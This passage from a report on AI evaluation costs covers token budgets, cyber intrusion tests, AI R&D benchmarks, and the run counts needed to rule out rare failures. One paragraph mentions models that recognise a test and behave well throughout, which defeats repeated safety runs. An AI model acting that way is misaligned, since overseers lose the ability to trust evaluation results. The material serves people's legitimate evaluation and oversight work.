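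*Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, an earlier study by AISI and the security company Irregular, found that success rates rose by about the same number of percentage points each time the token budget doubled. Each improvement of the same size therefore cost twice as much as the one before. The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have saved up to four-fifths of the cost of the longest runs, but would have wrongly concluded that the models could not do those tasks.

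Irregular suggests deciding where to stop by calculating the cost per success, which is the total spent on all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This figure is high when the budget is very small, because hardly any attempts succeed. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once the extra tokens go mostly to attempts with little chance of success. The most economical budget is the one with the lowest cost per success. That budget may still be too low for an overseer, because a determined attacker might not stop there.

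Better models do not make these tests much cheaper. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models solved harder tasks and solved them more reliably, but saved fewer tokens than might be expected. Newer models used fewer tokens to solve a task on four of the six benchmarks in this analysis, and the other two showed no clear change. Evaluators also move on to harder tasks, which cancels out the savings.

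### Task length and the tokens it requires

Many evaluators summarise an agent's ability as a time horizon, which is the length of task the agent can complete with a stated probability. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human takes. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, popularised this measure with its work on software tasks. AISI estimated horizons for cybersecurity tasks at an 80% success rate. The best models had a horizon of roughly 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task, and 14 hours with 50 million.

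A twentyfold increase in the budget thus lengthened the horizon about sevenfold. It also raised the measured rate of progress. AISI had found that the cyber horizon doubled every 4.7 months with a budget of 2.5 million tokens. For models of the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million, which shortens the doubling time by more than a third. An overseer who keeps the budget fixed to save money will underestimate both what the best models can do and how quickly they are improving.

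Longer tasks need larger budgets because they contain more work. For 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of its own cyber tasks, AISI looked up the fewest tokens with which any model had succeeded and compared them with the time a human needs. The relationship was a power law:

tokens needed = c × (human time)^b, with b between about 0.7 and 1.0

Here c is a constant. If b is 1, a task that takes a person ten times as long needs ten times as many tokens, and if b is 0.7, it needs about five times as many. The formula describes the successful run that used the fewest tokens on each task, so it gives roughly a minimum, and a cautious evaluator would allow considerably more. Individual tasks vary widely around the trend.

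AISI's rule of thumb is that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week-long task billions. These figures grow faster with task length than they would under the formula. With b at 1, a 40-hour week takes only 40 times as many tokens as an hour, so if an hour-long task used 5 million tokens, a week-long task would use 200 million. The number of tokens per hour was even lower in one of AISI's own examples, The Last Ones, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Models began to complete it at budgets of 30 million tokens, or 1.5 million per human hour. A billion tokens is probably a sensible budget for a hard week-long task, but it may be well above the minimum.

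How long a task takes a person is a poor guide to what it costs to run an agent on that task, though it is more useful for planning a whole set of tests. Bai and colleagues found only a modest link between experts' time estimates and token use. Nearly 7% of the tasks that experts thought would take under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average task they thought would take over an hour. Most of the tasks fell between a few minutes and a few hours of human time, and the link is probably easier to see over a wider range.

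### Agent tests as a share of pre-training compute

The ratio for question-and-answer tests, T ÷ 3D, also works for agents. T is now the number of tasks multiplied by the runs per task and the tokens per run. With training data of 15 trillion tokens, as before, AISI's cyber challenges give:

71 tasks × 5 runs × 50 million tokens = 17.8 billion tokens, or 0.04% of pre-training compute

If every run in the AISI study had used its full budget, the seven benchmarks together would have taken about 73 billion tokens per model, or 0.16%. Most runs stopped early because the model either found the answer or began to repeat itself. On Humanity's Last Exam, at most 4% of runs used their full budget.

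The largest budgets so far belong to MirrorCode, a benchmark that Epoch AI developed with METR. The agent has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. It can run the original, read the documentation and look at sample tests, and its version must produce exactly the same output, including on tests it has never seen. In the version that Epoch AI uses for its public rankings, there are 30 tasks with three runs each, and an attempt may use up to 10 billion tokens and seven days:

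30 tasks × 3 runs × 10 billion tokens = 900 billion tokens, or 2% of pre-training compute

This upper limit is fifty times the share for the cyber challenges and about ten thousand times the share for a typical question-and-answer benchmark of 100 million tokens. Few runs are likely to approach it, because an agent would have to process more than 16,000 tokens every second to use 10 billion tokens in seven days.

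At such speeds, nearly all the tokens would have to be re-reads of cached history. T ÷ 3D overstates the compute for these because it treats every token as if the model processed it from scratch. If nine-tenths of the tokens came from the cache and took almost no computation, MirrorCode's ceiling would fall from 2% to about 0.2%. Low chip utilisation during text generation has the opposite effect, because the same computation takes more chip time. Actual bills reflect both effects.

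### What agent tests cost in money

Ordinary agent tests cost a few dollars per run. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project led by researchers at Princeton University, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs with nine models, or $1.84 per run. AISI's cyber tasks, with a limit of 50 million tokens, cost an average of about $10 per run and never more than $60.

Longer tasks cost more. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* describes a run on one of the benchmark's largest tasks that lasted 19 days and cost $2,600. In a more typical success, Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology program of about 16,000 lines, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch estimates that the same work would take an engineer between 2 and 17 weeks. The result failed one test out of 2,001, so it does not strictly count as a solution. Opus 4.7 was the best model on the benchmark in June 2026, with a solve rate of 56%, according to Epoch AI's *The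 Epoch Brief* (2026).

The most recent example is Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated company network. AISI planted a weakness in earlier networks of this kind, but it planted no weakness in Zero Energy, according to its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that its median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, needed 42.6 hours and $429. The fastest run took just over five hours and cost about $50.

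These costs apply to a test that was somewhat easier than AISI intended. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that a configuration error gave the models more initial access than planned, and that no security team was trying to stop them. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, but AISI accepts that it might have succeeded with more tokens or time. Costs are also low partly because an agent stops once it breaks in, while one that fails may continue until it reaches its spending limit.

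The table compares the cost of these tests with that of a $500 million final training run, the low end of the range estimated earlier for a leading model in 2026.

| Test of one model | Calculation | Approximate cost | Share of a $500 million final training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holistic Agent Leaderboard | $40,000 ÷ 9 models | $4,400 | 0.0009% |
| AISI cyber challenges | 71 tasks × 5 runs × $10 | $3,600 | 0.0007% |
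| Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 runs × $168 | $2,000 | 0.0004% |
| MirrorCode, if every run cost $2,600 | 30 tasks × 3 runs × $2,600 | $234,000 | 0.05% |

The AISI challenges cost far less in money than the 0.04% the formula gave for compute, partly because many runs ended early and partly because cached tokens are cheap. The MirrorCode figure is high for a typical run, but it is not a strict maximum. If AISI's most expensive run used all 50 million of its tokens, it cost no more than $1.20 per million. At that price, MirrorCode's full 900 billion tokens would cost about $1.1 million, or 0.2% of the cost of the final training run.

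Even that is a small fraction of the cost of training, but it would be very expensive for an academic group, and the cost would soon become noticeable for a public body that tests many models on many benchmarks. None of these figures include the work of building the tests, which took five months for Zero Energy.

### Falling prices and rising bills

One trend lowers the cost of agent tests and another raises it. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) used benchmark results and old price lists to calculate how the cost of running a benchmark changed between April 2024 and November 2025. The price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. After allowing for cheaper hardware and stronger competition, they attribute a factor of about 3 a year to better algorithms.

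Over the same period, the cost of running the best available model rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, depending on the benchmark. Frontier models became larger and reasoned at greater length, which outweighed the fall in the price per token. An overseer who must test each new frontier model has to pay this rising cost and cannot save money by testing last year's models instead.

Training costs are also rising, by a factor of 2.4 a year in the historical study by Cottier and colleagues. Suppose a test costs 0.05% of the final training run today. If test costs triple every year while training costs grow by a factor of 2.4, the test will reach 1% of the final run in about thirteen years. If test costs grow by a factor of 18 a year, it will take a year and a half. Both growth rates for test costs come from short question-and-answer and coding benchmarks over less than two years, and the higher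 rate could hardly last long. On Zero Energy, the median cost recently fell by 60% from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra.

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord asked whether agents were becoming more expensive relative to the work they do. Using a METR chart of how time horizons lengthen with spending, Ord divided the cost of a task at an agent's 50% time horizon by the number of hours the task takes a human, to get a rough equivalent of an hourly wage. At their most economical, the agents cost between 40 cents an hour (Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and $40 an hour (OpenAI's o3), compared with $120 for a human engineer. They cost much more near the limit of their abilities, where o3 needed $350 an hour to reach its full horizon of an hour and a half.

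Agents with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs, which Ord considers moderate evidence that these costs are rising exponentially. If so, some of the progress in time horizons comes from higher spending, and agents will be able to do long tasks well before anyone can afford to use them for such tasks. Ord warns that the chart covers few models and that METR estimated the prices of some OpenAI models, including o3, from those of the expensive o1.

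Critics reply that this method exaggerates the cost of a typical task. METR's chart shows the most an agent may spend on any one task, and raising that limit lengthens the horizon largely because the agent can then finish a few tasks much longer than the horizon. Dividing the limit by the horizon therefore applies the hourly cost of the longest tasks to ordinary ones. In METR's run data, GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of $1.29, while under Ord's method a horizon of that length requires a budget of more than $10. On tasks near their 50% horizons, recent frontier models cost about 3% as much as human labour, and this share has not risen from one model to the next.

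Epoch's gotree example supports the lower figure. At $120 an hour, 2 to 17 weeks of an engineer's time would cost between about $10,000 and $82,000, so the agent's $251 was between 0.3% and 2.6% of the human cost. The critics have the better case on the cost of using an agent. But the 3% figure covers only successful runs, and an evaluator also pays for the failed ones. In tests for dangerous abilities, runs that fail after using the full budget are often the most informative, because they are evidence that the model cannot yet do the task. The spending limit that Ord used is therefore closer to the actual cost of such tests.

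Falling prices are a reason to run expensive tests, because an ability that is expensive to test today will soon be cheap to use. Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI found in 2025 that the price of tokens from models of a given ability was falling by a factor of between 10 and 1,000 a year, faster than the factor of 5 to 10 that Gundlach and colleagues measured. Even at the slower rate, a $2,600 run would cost between $260 and $520 a year later. An overseer who tests only at budgets that ordinary users can afford now will learn about a dangerous ability at about the time it becomes widely affordable.

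### Tasks that take a person a year

If agents continue to improve, evaluators will want to test them on tasks that take a person a year. No such benchmark exists, so the following figures are only an illustration. They extend the power law to a working year of 2,000 hours from two starting points: the 30 million tokens that were enough for the 20-hour task The Last Ones, and AISI's rougher figure of a billion tokens for a week. In each range, the lower value uses an exponent of 0.7 and the higher value an exponent of 1.

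| Starting point | Tokens for a year-long task | 90 runs, as a share of pre-training compute | 500 runs, as a share of pre-training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 million tokens for 20 hours | 0.75–3 billion | 0.15–0.6% | 0.8–3.3% |
| 1 billion tokens for 40 hours | 15–50 billion | 3–10% | 17–56% |

The figure of 90 runs comes from MirrorCode, and 500 runs would allow five on each of 100 tasks. At the top of the table, testing still takes little compute compared with pre-training. At the bottom right, a single set of tests takes more than half as much compute as pre-training, and an overseer would need computing resources on the scale of a developer's.

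An estimate in dollars is more moderate. A year of an engineer's time at $120 an hour comes to $240,000. If an agent still cost 3% of that, one run would cost $7,200, and 500 runs would cost $3.6 million, or 0.7% of a $500 million final training run. Failed runs would raise the total, but unless they cost many times as much as successful ones, it would stay well below the highest estimates in the table, which treat every cached token as new.

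The extrapolation could be wrong for several reasons. The power law is based on tasks in software and cybersecurity, nearly all of them far shorter than a year, and the exponent may change beyond that range. Models may learn to do the same work with fewer tokens. Developers may train on more data or spend more on reinforcement learning, and either would reduce the ratio by increasing the cost of the final run.

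Developers could also increase the ratio by spending less on training and more on test-time compute, the computation a model uses while it works on a task. If a developer trained a model on a tenth as much data and compensated by letting it use ten times as many tokens per task, T ÷ 3D would rise a hundredfold. Ord has argued that this could undermine regulation based on training compute, because a model below the legal threshold might become as capable as models above it with enough test-time compute. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* objects that test-time compute has diminishing returns and that performance levels off after a certain number of tokens. AISI's results partly support each view. Scores on HealthBench levelled off almost at once, but all ten models on the cyber challenges were still improving at 50 million tokens. Extra tokens cannot replace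 training in every field, but they help most in cybersecurity, which is one of overseers' main concerns.

Very long tasks also take time to test. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, worries that the only way to find out how a model performs on them may be to run very long tests. More chips let an evaluator run many attempts at once, but they do little to shorten a single attempt, because each step depends on the one before. Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree between about 6 and 50 times as fast as Epoch thinks a human could. At those speeds, a task that takes a person a year would take an agent between two days and two weeks of continuous work. Epoch's 19-day run shows that an attempt can take longer, and Epoch now stops every attempt in its rankings after seven days. Developers release new models every few weeks or months, so even an overseer with plenty of money may not have time to finish such a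 test before the release, let alone fix a faulty test and run it again.

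## Tests in which the AI trains other models

A test of AI research ability needs chips to train other models as well as tokens for the agent, so its cost has two parts:

cost of a run = tokens × price per token + chip-hours × price per chip-hour

Cheaper tokens reduce only the first term. An experiment that needs eight hours on an H100 chip needs them however cheap the agent is.

Testers want to measure research ability because a model that can do AI research could speed up the development of its own successors. Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues warn in *MLE-bench* (2024) that AI research might then advance faster than people can understand its effects or make the resulting models safe. Anthropic's safety policy now includes a threshold for this acceleration. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the company reaches the threshold when its models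 improve twice as fast as they did before AI contributed much to the work, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

### The designs of 2024 and 2025

RE-Bench, which METR released in 2024, has seven research tasks. An agent gets eight hours on each, with one to six H100s. Hugging Face calculates that one attempt at every task takes 56 to 336 chip-hours, or $140 to $840 at $2.50 an hour, excluding the cost of tokens. METR gave human experts the same time and chips, so an evaluator who shortens the runs to save money can no longer compare the agent's results with theirs.

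One attempt per task also understates what a model can do. In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, a blog post by METR staff, joelbkr recalls that they expected RE-Bench scores to level off with more attempts, but the scores kept rising. Agents can see their own scores on most of these tasks, so a scaffold can try many times and keep the best result. Twenty attempts at each task would cost $2,800 to $16,800 in chip time.

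OpenAI's MLE-bench uses 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive models. For each competition, an agent has 24 hours and one A10, a much less powerful chip than the H100. That makes 1,800 chip-hours, which Hugging Face prices at $2,700. Tokens for o1-preview, the best model tested, bring the total to about $5,500.

The weaker models of 2024 made little use of this hardware. GPT-4o won medals in 9.1% of competitions with no A10, 8.7% with one and 10.2% with two, and the differences are within the margin of error. Chan and colleagues read several logs from the runs with two A10s and found no attempt to use the second.

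In *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) asked agents to replicate 20 machine-learning papers without seeing the original code. Each attempt lasted up to 12 hours on an A10 GPU. The researchers then ran the agent's code on a fresh machine, and a second model graded the results against 8,316 criteria across the 20 papers. An attempt with o1 cost about $400 in tokens and other API fees, or $8,000 for all the papers, and grading added $1,320. Hugging Face puts the total at about $9,500. The 240 GPU-hours account for only about $360 of that, so most of the cost was for tokens.

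*Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (2026) puts the cost of a full PaperBench evaluation, with GPT-5.4 as the grader, at about $832, much less than before. Chip time increased, however, because each attempt could run for up to 24 hours on an H20 chip, or up to 480 chip-hours for the 20 papers.

Evaluators have tried to avoid training models during the test. A cheaper version of PaperBench grades the agent's code without running it, which halves the cost of the attempts and cuts the cost of grading to $10 a paper. But o1's scores on this version correlated only weakly with its scores on the full test (r = 0.48). NAS-Bench-101, a 2019 benchmark for methods of designing neural networks, used over 100 years of chip time to train all the possible designs in advance, so that later users could look up the results. This works only if the evaluator can list every possible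 experiment beforehand, which rules out open-ended research.

### TasteVal and other tests of 2026

In October 2026, Jaffe and Sherburn, who had both worked on MLE-bench and PaperBench, published *TasteVal*, a test of how well models choose experiments. The model under test designs experiments and interprets the results, while the same coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, always carries out the experiments on one H100. A run ends after 40 chip-hours or 120 hours of elapsed time. The eight tasks cover subjects such as selecting pre-training data and fine-tuning models.

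The main score is the compute an expert needs to reach a given result, divided by the compute the model needs. If the expert uses 40 chip-hours and the model uses 20, the model scores 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

Runs with Opus 5.5 cost an average of $282, including up to $100 for the chip. Six runs on each of the eight tasks would cost about $13,500 and take up to 1,920 chip-hours, but Opus 5.5 refused one task, so the actual cost was nearer $11,800. The 24 comparison runs by human experts averaged $9,123 each, or $219,000 in all, though an evaluator has to pay for them only once.

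Evaluators could cut the token bill substantially. In preliminary experiments, Jaffe and Sherburn reduced the cost of the model under test about fivefold by making better use of cached text, with no effect on performance. Cutting chip time is riskier. Stopping each run after 30 chip-hours would save a quarter of the chip cost, but it would underrate Claude Fable 5.1 more than the older GPT-5, because 43% of Claude Fable 5.1's runs still improved their solution after that point, compared with 21% of GPT-5's.

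Other current tests use similar amounts of hardware. In PostTrainBench, an agent has ten hours on one H100 to post-train a small language model. ResearchGym is based on five recent papers, and the agent must beat their baselines without seeing their methods. Three attempts at each task take about 360 chip-hours and cost between $540 and $1,260. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark involves no training. It has 92 pairs of proposals for safety research and checks whether a model prefers the same ones as experienced researchers. It is cheap to run, but it measures only agreement with experts, not whether the preferred experiment would have worked.

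| Test of one model | Chip-hours | Approximate cost | Share of a $500 million final training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (2024), one attempt per task | 56–336 (H100) | $140–$840, chips only | 0.00003–0.0002% |
| MLE-bench (2024), one attempt per task | 1,800 (A10) | $5,500 | 0.001% |
| PaperBench (2025), one attempt per paper | 240 (A10) | $9,500 | 0.002% |
| TasteVal (2026), six runs per task | 1,920 (H100) | $13,500 | 0.003% |

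The chip time in these tests is therefore no obstacle to a public body. It is small because the experiments are small.

### A benchmark that costs more than training

In physics simulation, testing can already cost much more than training. *The Well* (Ohana, McCabe and colleagues, 2024) collects 16 datasets of simulated physical systems, from sound waves to supernovae. Researchers use them to train networks that predict how a system will develop, which can be much faster than calculating it in full. Each baseline network trained for up to 12 hours on one H100.

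To test a new architecture, meaning a new design for such a network, researchers train it separately on every dataset. They also try five learning rates, a setting that controls how strongly the network adjusts after each batch, because a badly chosen one can make a good design look poor:

16 datasets × 5 learning rates × 12 hours = 960 chip-hours

Testing the architecture takes 80 times as much compute as one training run and costs about $2,400. The multiple is smaller if only the best baseline for each dataset is counted. *PhysiX* (2025), which introduces a rival model, counts this way and gives a total of 96 chip-hours for eight datasets. On that basis, all 16 datasets would take 16 times as much compute as one run.

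Neither multiple applies to the usual tests of frontier language models. The Well tests a design, so every measurement requires training a new network, whereas a developer trains a frontier model once and every evaluator uses that same model. The Well's training runs also cost only about $30 each. If token bills and chip bills are comparable, 80 of them cost less than the twelve runs of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy would at their median price.

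### Does a faithful test need frontier-scale experiments?

Evaluating a frontier model could still cost more than training it. Suppose an overseer wants to know whether an AI can improve how developers train frontier models. The AI would propose a change to a training method, and the direct way to test it would be to train one frontier model with the change and one without. Testing a single change this way would cost twice as much as a final training run.

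Current tests use far less compute than a frontier training run. At 35% utilisation, TasteVal's 40 chip-hours provide about 5×10^19 FLOP, one ten-millionth of the 5×10^26 FLOP in the earlier example of a frontier run. A method that helps a small model may not help a large one, and an agent that manages one chip well may fail with a cluster of 100,000. Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge that their tasks may overstate research ability for this reason. The following figures show what TasteVal's 48 runs would cost if each had more chip time.

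| Chip time per run | Share of a $500 million final training run | Cost of 48 runs | Total as a share of that final run |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 (TasteVal) | 0.00002% | $4,800 | 0.001% |
| $100,000 | 0.02% | $4.8 million | 1% |
| $5 million | 1% | $240 million | 48% |
| $500 million | 100% | $24 billion | 4,800% |

An overseer could afford the second row, but the third would need a budget close to a developer's.

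Developers cannot afford the experiments in the last row either, which is the best reason to doubt that a faithful test needs them. Their researchers try ideas on smaller models, keep the ones that seem to work and extrapolate to larger models. Getting reliable answers from small experiments is a large part of a researcher's skill, and a test can measure that skill without a frontier run. But an experiment that a developer considers small may still be thousands of times larger than one in TasteVal.

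Small experiments predict some results of large ones better than others. The best evidence concerns pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues found in 2020 that loss falls along a smooth curve as compute grows, so a developer can train several small models and extend the curve to estimate a larger model's loss. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, still describes loss as an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pre-training. However, loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, which now accounts for much of what agents can do. An AI researcher also has to judge which of two training methods will work better at large scale, and a smooth curve for one does not guarantee that the other, slightly better at small scale, will stay ahead.

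The evidence that AI research skill carries over to frontier research is weaker. When Jaffe and Sherburn apply their results to forecasts of AI progress, they assume that skill grows as fast in frontier research as on their tasks. They tested one difference between the benchmark and real research by hiding the scoring method on four tasks, and the scores of two Claude models fell to 49% and 40% of their usual values. The similar drops suggest that a simplified test may overstate how good models are but still show how fast they improve, though with only four tasks neither drop was statistically significant.

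Capped budgets keep such tests affordable but introduce the opposite error, understating what the AI can do. In PostTrainBench, some agents stopped after two to four of their ten hours, although longer runs tended to score higher. joelbkr argues that many benchmarks understate ability because the AI gets far less money to spend than a person would cost. On TasteVal, Opus 5.5 beat the experts at about a thirtieth of their cost per run, so a larger budget might have widened its lead. A capped score is best read as a minimum for the AI's ability on similar tasks, but not on frontier research, where the tasks are larger and messier.

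Overseers can also use experiments that developers have already paid for. A developer that uses AI in its own research has records of what the AI did and whether the resulting models improved. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), outside evaluators examined internal evidence of this sort. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), they estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (range roughly 1.3 to 3 times). They thought AI's own contribution probably explained most of the increase.

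These records come from research at full scale, and reading them takes little compute. They are harder to interpret than a test score because a company's progress also depends on its chips and staff. METR reports that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic removed most of the most informative parts from the published version. Records also show acceleration only after it has begun, whereas a new model can be tested before its developer starts using it.

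Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several organisations work inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also proposes publishing regular figures on how much of the research AI performs and how the company divides its compute. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, who test public models for METR, report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that research abilities are getting harder to measure from outside. An overseer without access to a developer's records could still run experiments a thousand times larger than TasteVal's for about 1% of the cost of a final training run. But a frontier run would use about 10,000 times as much compute as each test run, and the overseer would have to trust that the results hold at that scale.

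## Repeated runs and ways to need fewer of them

A language model generates each token partly at random, so it can succeed at a task in one run and fail in the next. Even short answers vary between runs. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) compared single responses from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, with the majority verdict of 20 responses to the same prompt. The verdict from a single response differed from that majority on about 7.5% of prompts, and the verdict from three responses differed on about 5%. Evaluators therefore repeat their tests, and each repeat adds to the cost.

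### How cost grows with precision

If a model succeeds at a task with probability p and an evaluator makes n independent runs, the measured success rate will typically differ from p by about one standard error:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

At a success rate of 50%, 100 runs give a standard error of √(0.25 ÷ 100) = 0.05, or 5 percentage points. The true rate lies within two standard errors of the measured rate about 95% of the time, so if the measured rate is 50%, the true rate is probably between 40% and 60%. Because the number of runs is under a square root, halving the standard error takes four times as many runs, and a standard error of 1 percentage point takes 2,500 runs.

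The formula assumes that runs are independent, but repeated runs of the same task are only partly so. Suppose a benchmark has 20 tasks with five runs each, and the model always solves ten of them and never solves the other ten. The 100 runs then provide no more information about tasks of this kind than one run of each task would, and the standard error is 11 points instead of 5. An evaluator who wants to know how good a model is in general should add more tasks before adding more repeats. Repeats are more useful for measuring how reliably the model does one particular task.

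### Rare failures and the rule of three

Failures that hardly ever happen need a different calculation. If a model fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for n gives the rule of three:

clean runs needed for 95% confidence ≈ 3 ÷ p

To show that a failure happens less than once in 10,000 runs, an evaluator needs about 30,000 runs without a single failure. In the table, such tests cost $168 a run, the median for GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy.

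| What the evaluator wants to establish | Runs | Cost | Share of a $500 million final training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| A success rate near 50%, standard error 5 points | 100 | $16,800 | 0.003% |
| The same, standard error 1 point | 2,500 | $420,000 | 0.08% |
| Failures rarer than 1 in 100 | 300 | $50,000 | 0.01% |
| Failures rarer than 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | $5 million | 1% |
| Failures rarer than 1 in a million | 3 million | $504 million | 101% |

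In the last row, a single test costs as much as the final training run, even though the task and the price per run haven't changed. Time becomes a problem at far fewer runs. At 15.4 hours each, 30,000 runs would take 19 days even with 1,000 running at once.

These costs also assume that none of the 30,000 runs fails. One failure raises the number of runs needed for the same conclusion to about 47,000. A model that fails on average once in 20,000 runs, half the permitted rate, still has a 78% chance of failing at least once in 30,000 runs, so an evaluator who wants good models to pass has to plan for a larger test.

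Many of an overseer's questions are about rare events, such as whether an agent will ever delete data it was told to keep, attack a real system by mistake, or explain how to make a weapon despite its safeguards. By contrast, when an overseer asks how often a model can break into a practice network, it hardly matters whether the answer is 40% or 60%. Rare failures add up when a model has many users. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, point out that a one-in-a-million failure will happen about once a day in a model that answers a million requests a day. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) adds that if a billion people run agents continuously, even one-in-a-billion failures will be common.

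To show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, evaluators must also rule out rare successes, because an attacker can keep trying. If a model fails all 12 attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 22%. Likewise, GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 attempts on Zero Energy show only that it succeeds at least 78% of the time.

Tests that need only one short answer per prompt are much cheaper. At an assumed cent per answer, 30,000 answers cost $300 and three million cost $30,000. But current safety benchmarks are far too small to rule out rare harms, according to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026). AdvBench, a well-known set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, so a clean result only rules out failure rates above about 0.6%. If an overseer initially thinks a model is equally likely to fail once in 1,000 prompts or once in 2,000, a clean AdvBench result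 should lower their probability of the higher rate only from 50% to about 43%. For harms that occur in about one response in 100, however, 520 prompts are plenty.

Kaur also shows that a test that better distinguishes safe models from unsafe ones can replace many runs. If an attack succeeds 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% of the time against a safe one, one failed attempt is as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean prompts in the one-in-1,000 case. These numbers are illustrative, and the attack's success rate has to differ between the two models. An attack that succeeds 90% of the time against both provides no evidence. Repeats also don't help much if the model recognises the test and behaves well throughout, because the runs are then no longer independent.

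### When every repeat has to succeed

An average score doesn't show how reliably an agent can repeat a success. On τ-bench, which tests agents on customer-service tasks, performance can fall from 60% on a single run to 25% when the agent must succeed in all eight runs of a task, according to figures Hugging Face quotes from earlier work. If the agent had a 60% chance on every task, it would succeed eight times in a row less than 2% of the time. Its chances must therefore vary between tasks. It solves some nearly every time, and much of the rest of its 60% score comes from tasks it solves only sometimes.

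The second number is more useful to a user who depends on the agent. METR notes that going from 95% to 100% reliability can be worth far more than going from 40% to 45%, and describes a scale that counts the nines, so 90% is one, 99% is two and 99.9% is three. By the rule of three, demonstrating each further nine takes ten times as many runs without a failure.

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard cost $40,000 with only one run per configuration. Hugging Face calculates that eight runs would cost about $320,000, and that eight runs of PaperBench would raise its cost for one agent from $9,500 to more than $75,000. Divided among the leaderboard's nine models, $320,000 is about $36,000 each, or 0.007% of a $500 million final training run. By April 2026 the leaderboard's operators had paused testing new models to work on reliability.

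### Fewer tasks, fewer repeats

A task that every agent solves, or that none does, cannot show which agent is better. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) proposes keeping only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier attempts solved. Results on these tasks are more informative about an agent's ability, as measured by the same p × (1 − p) that appears in the standard error. This value is 0.25 for a task with a 50% pass rate, 0.21 at 30% or 70%, and only 0.09 at 10%.

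On seven agent benchmarks, this filter removed 44–70% of the tasks and kept the rankings nearly intact, with an average correlation of 0.93 to 0.95 with the full results. Testing an agent on six of them typically cost about $720, and the filter saved about $450. Hugging Face puts the reduction at 2- to 3.5-fold, compared with 100- to 200-fold for static tests. Agent benchmarks can be cut less than static tests because most have only dozens or hundreds of tasks. The result also depends on the scaffold.

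The filter works badly when few tasks are of medium difficulty. SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark, had only four such tasks out of 65. The filter also requires five to ten agents to take the full test first, and a sudden jump in ability can make the chosen tasks too easy. Smaller tests preserve rankings better than absolute scores. When Ndzomga used the best selection method for each benchmark on agents with an unfamiliar scaffold, the smaller tests still ranked the agents well (correlation 0.92) but explained only 65% of the variation in full scores.

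Those weaknesses matter little to someone choosing a coding assistant. But an overseer usually needs the absolute score, and the filter removes the tasks that hardly any earlier agent could do, which is where a new dangerous ability would probably show up first.

Another way to save is to keep all the tasks but stop repeating them once the answer is clear. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes optstop, an open-source tool from AISI that does this. During the test, it recalculates the range in which the model's true score probably lies, both for each question and for the whole group. It stops when that range is narrow enough, for example five points wide, or when more data no longer narrows it. Otherwise, the test runs to its planned end.

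Pilditch tried the tool on nine combinations of scoring method and performance level, nearly all with 200 questions and ten runs each. Every test ran in full while optstop recorded where it would have stopped, so the full and shortened versions could be compared on the same answers. Stopping early would have avoided between 57% and 97% of the runs and changed the scores by 0.6 points on average and 2.2 at most.

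The savings were 93–97% for scores on a continuous scale and 59–84% for pass-or-fail scores, because each continuous score carries more information. For both kinds of score, savings were smallest for middling scores. The questions that are best for ranking agents therefore also need the most repeats, so an evaluator who combines the two methods should expect less than the product of their savings.

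Early stopping is most dangerous when successes are rare. In a simulation with a true success rate of 0.65%, the tool stopped after 120 runs and estimated 2.7%. With its safeguard on, it continued to 910 runs and estimated 0.8%. The safeguard treats the range of uncertainty as five times wider than it is, and by default it applies when the estimated success rate is below 1%. Early stopping cannot reduce the number of runs in the 30,000 clean runs case, because the conclusion depends on all of them.

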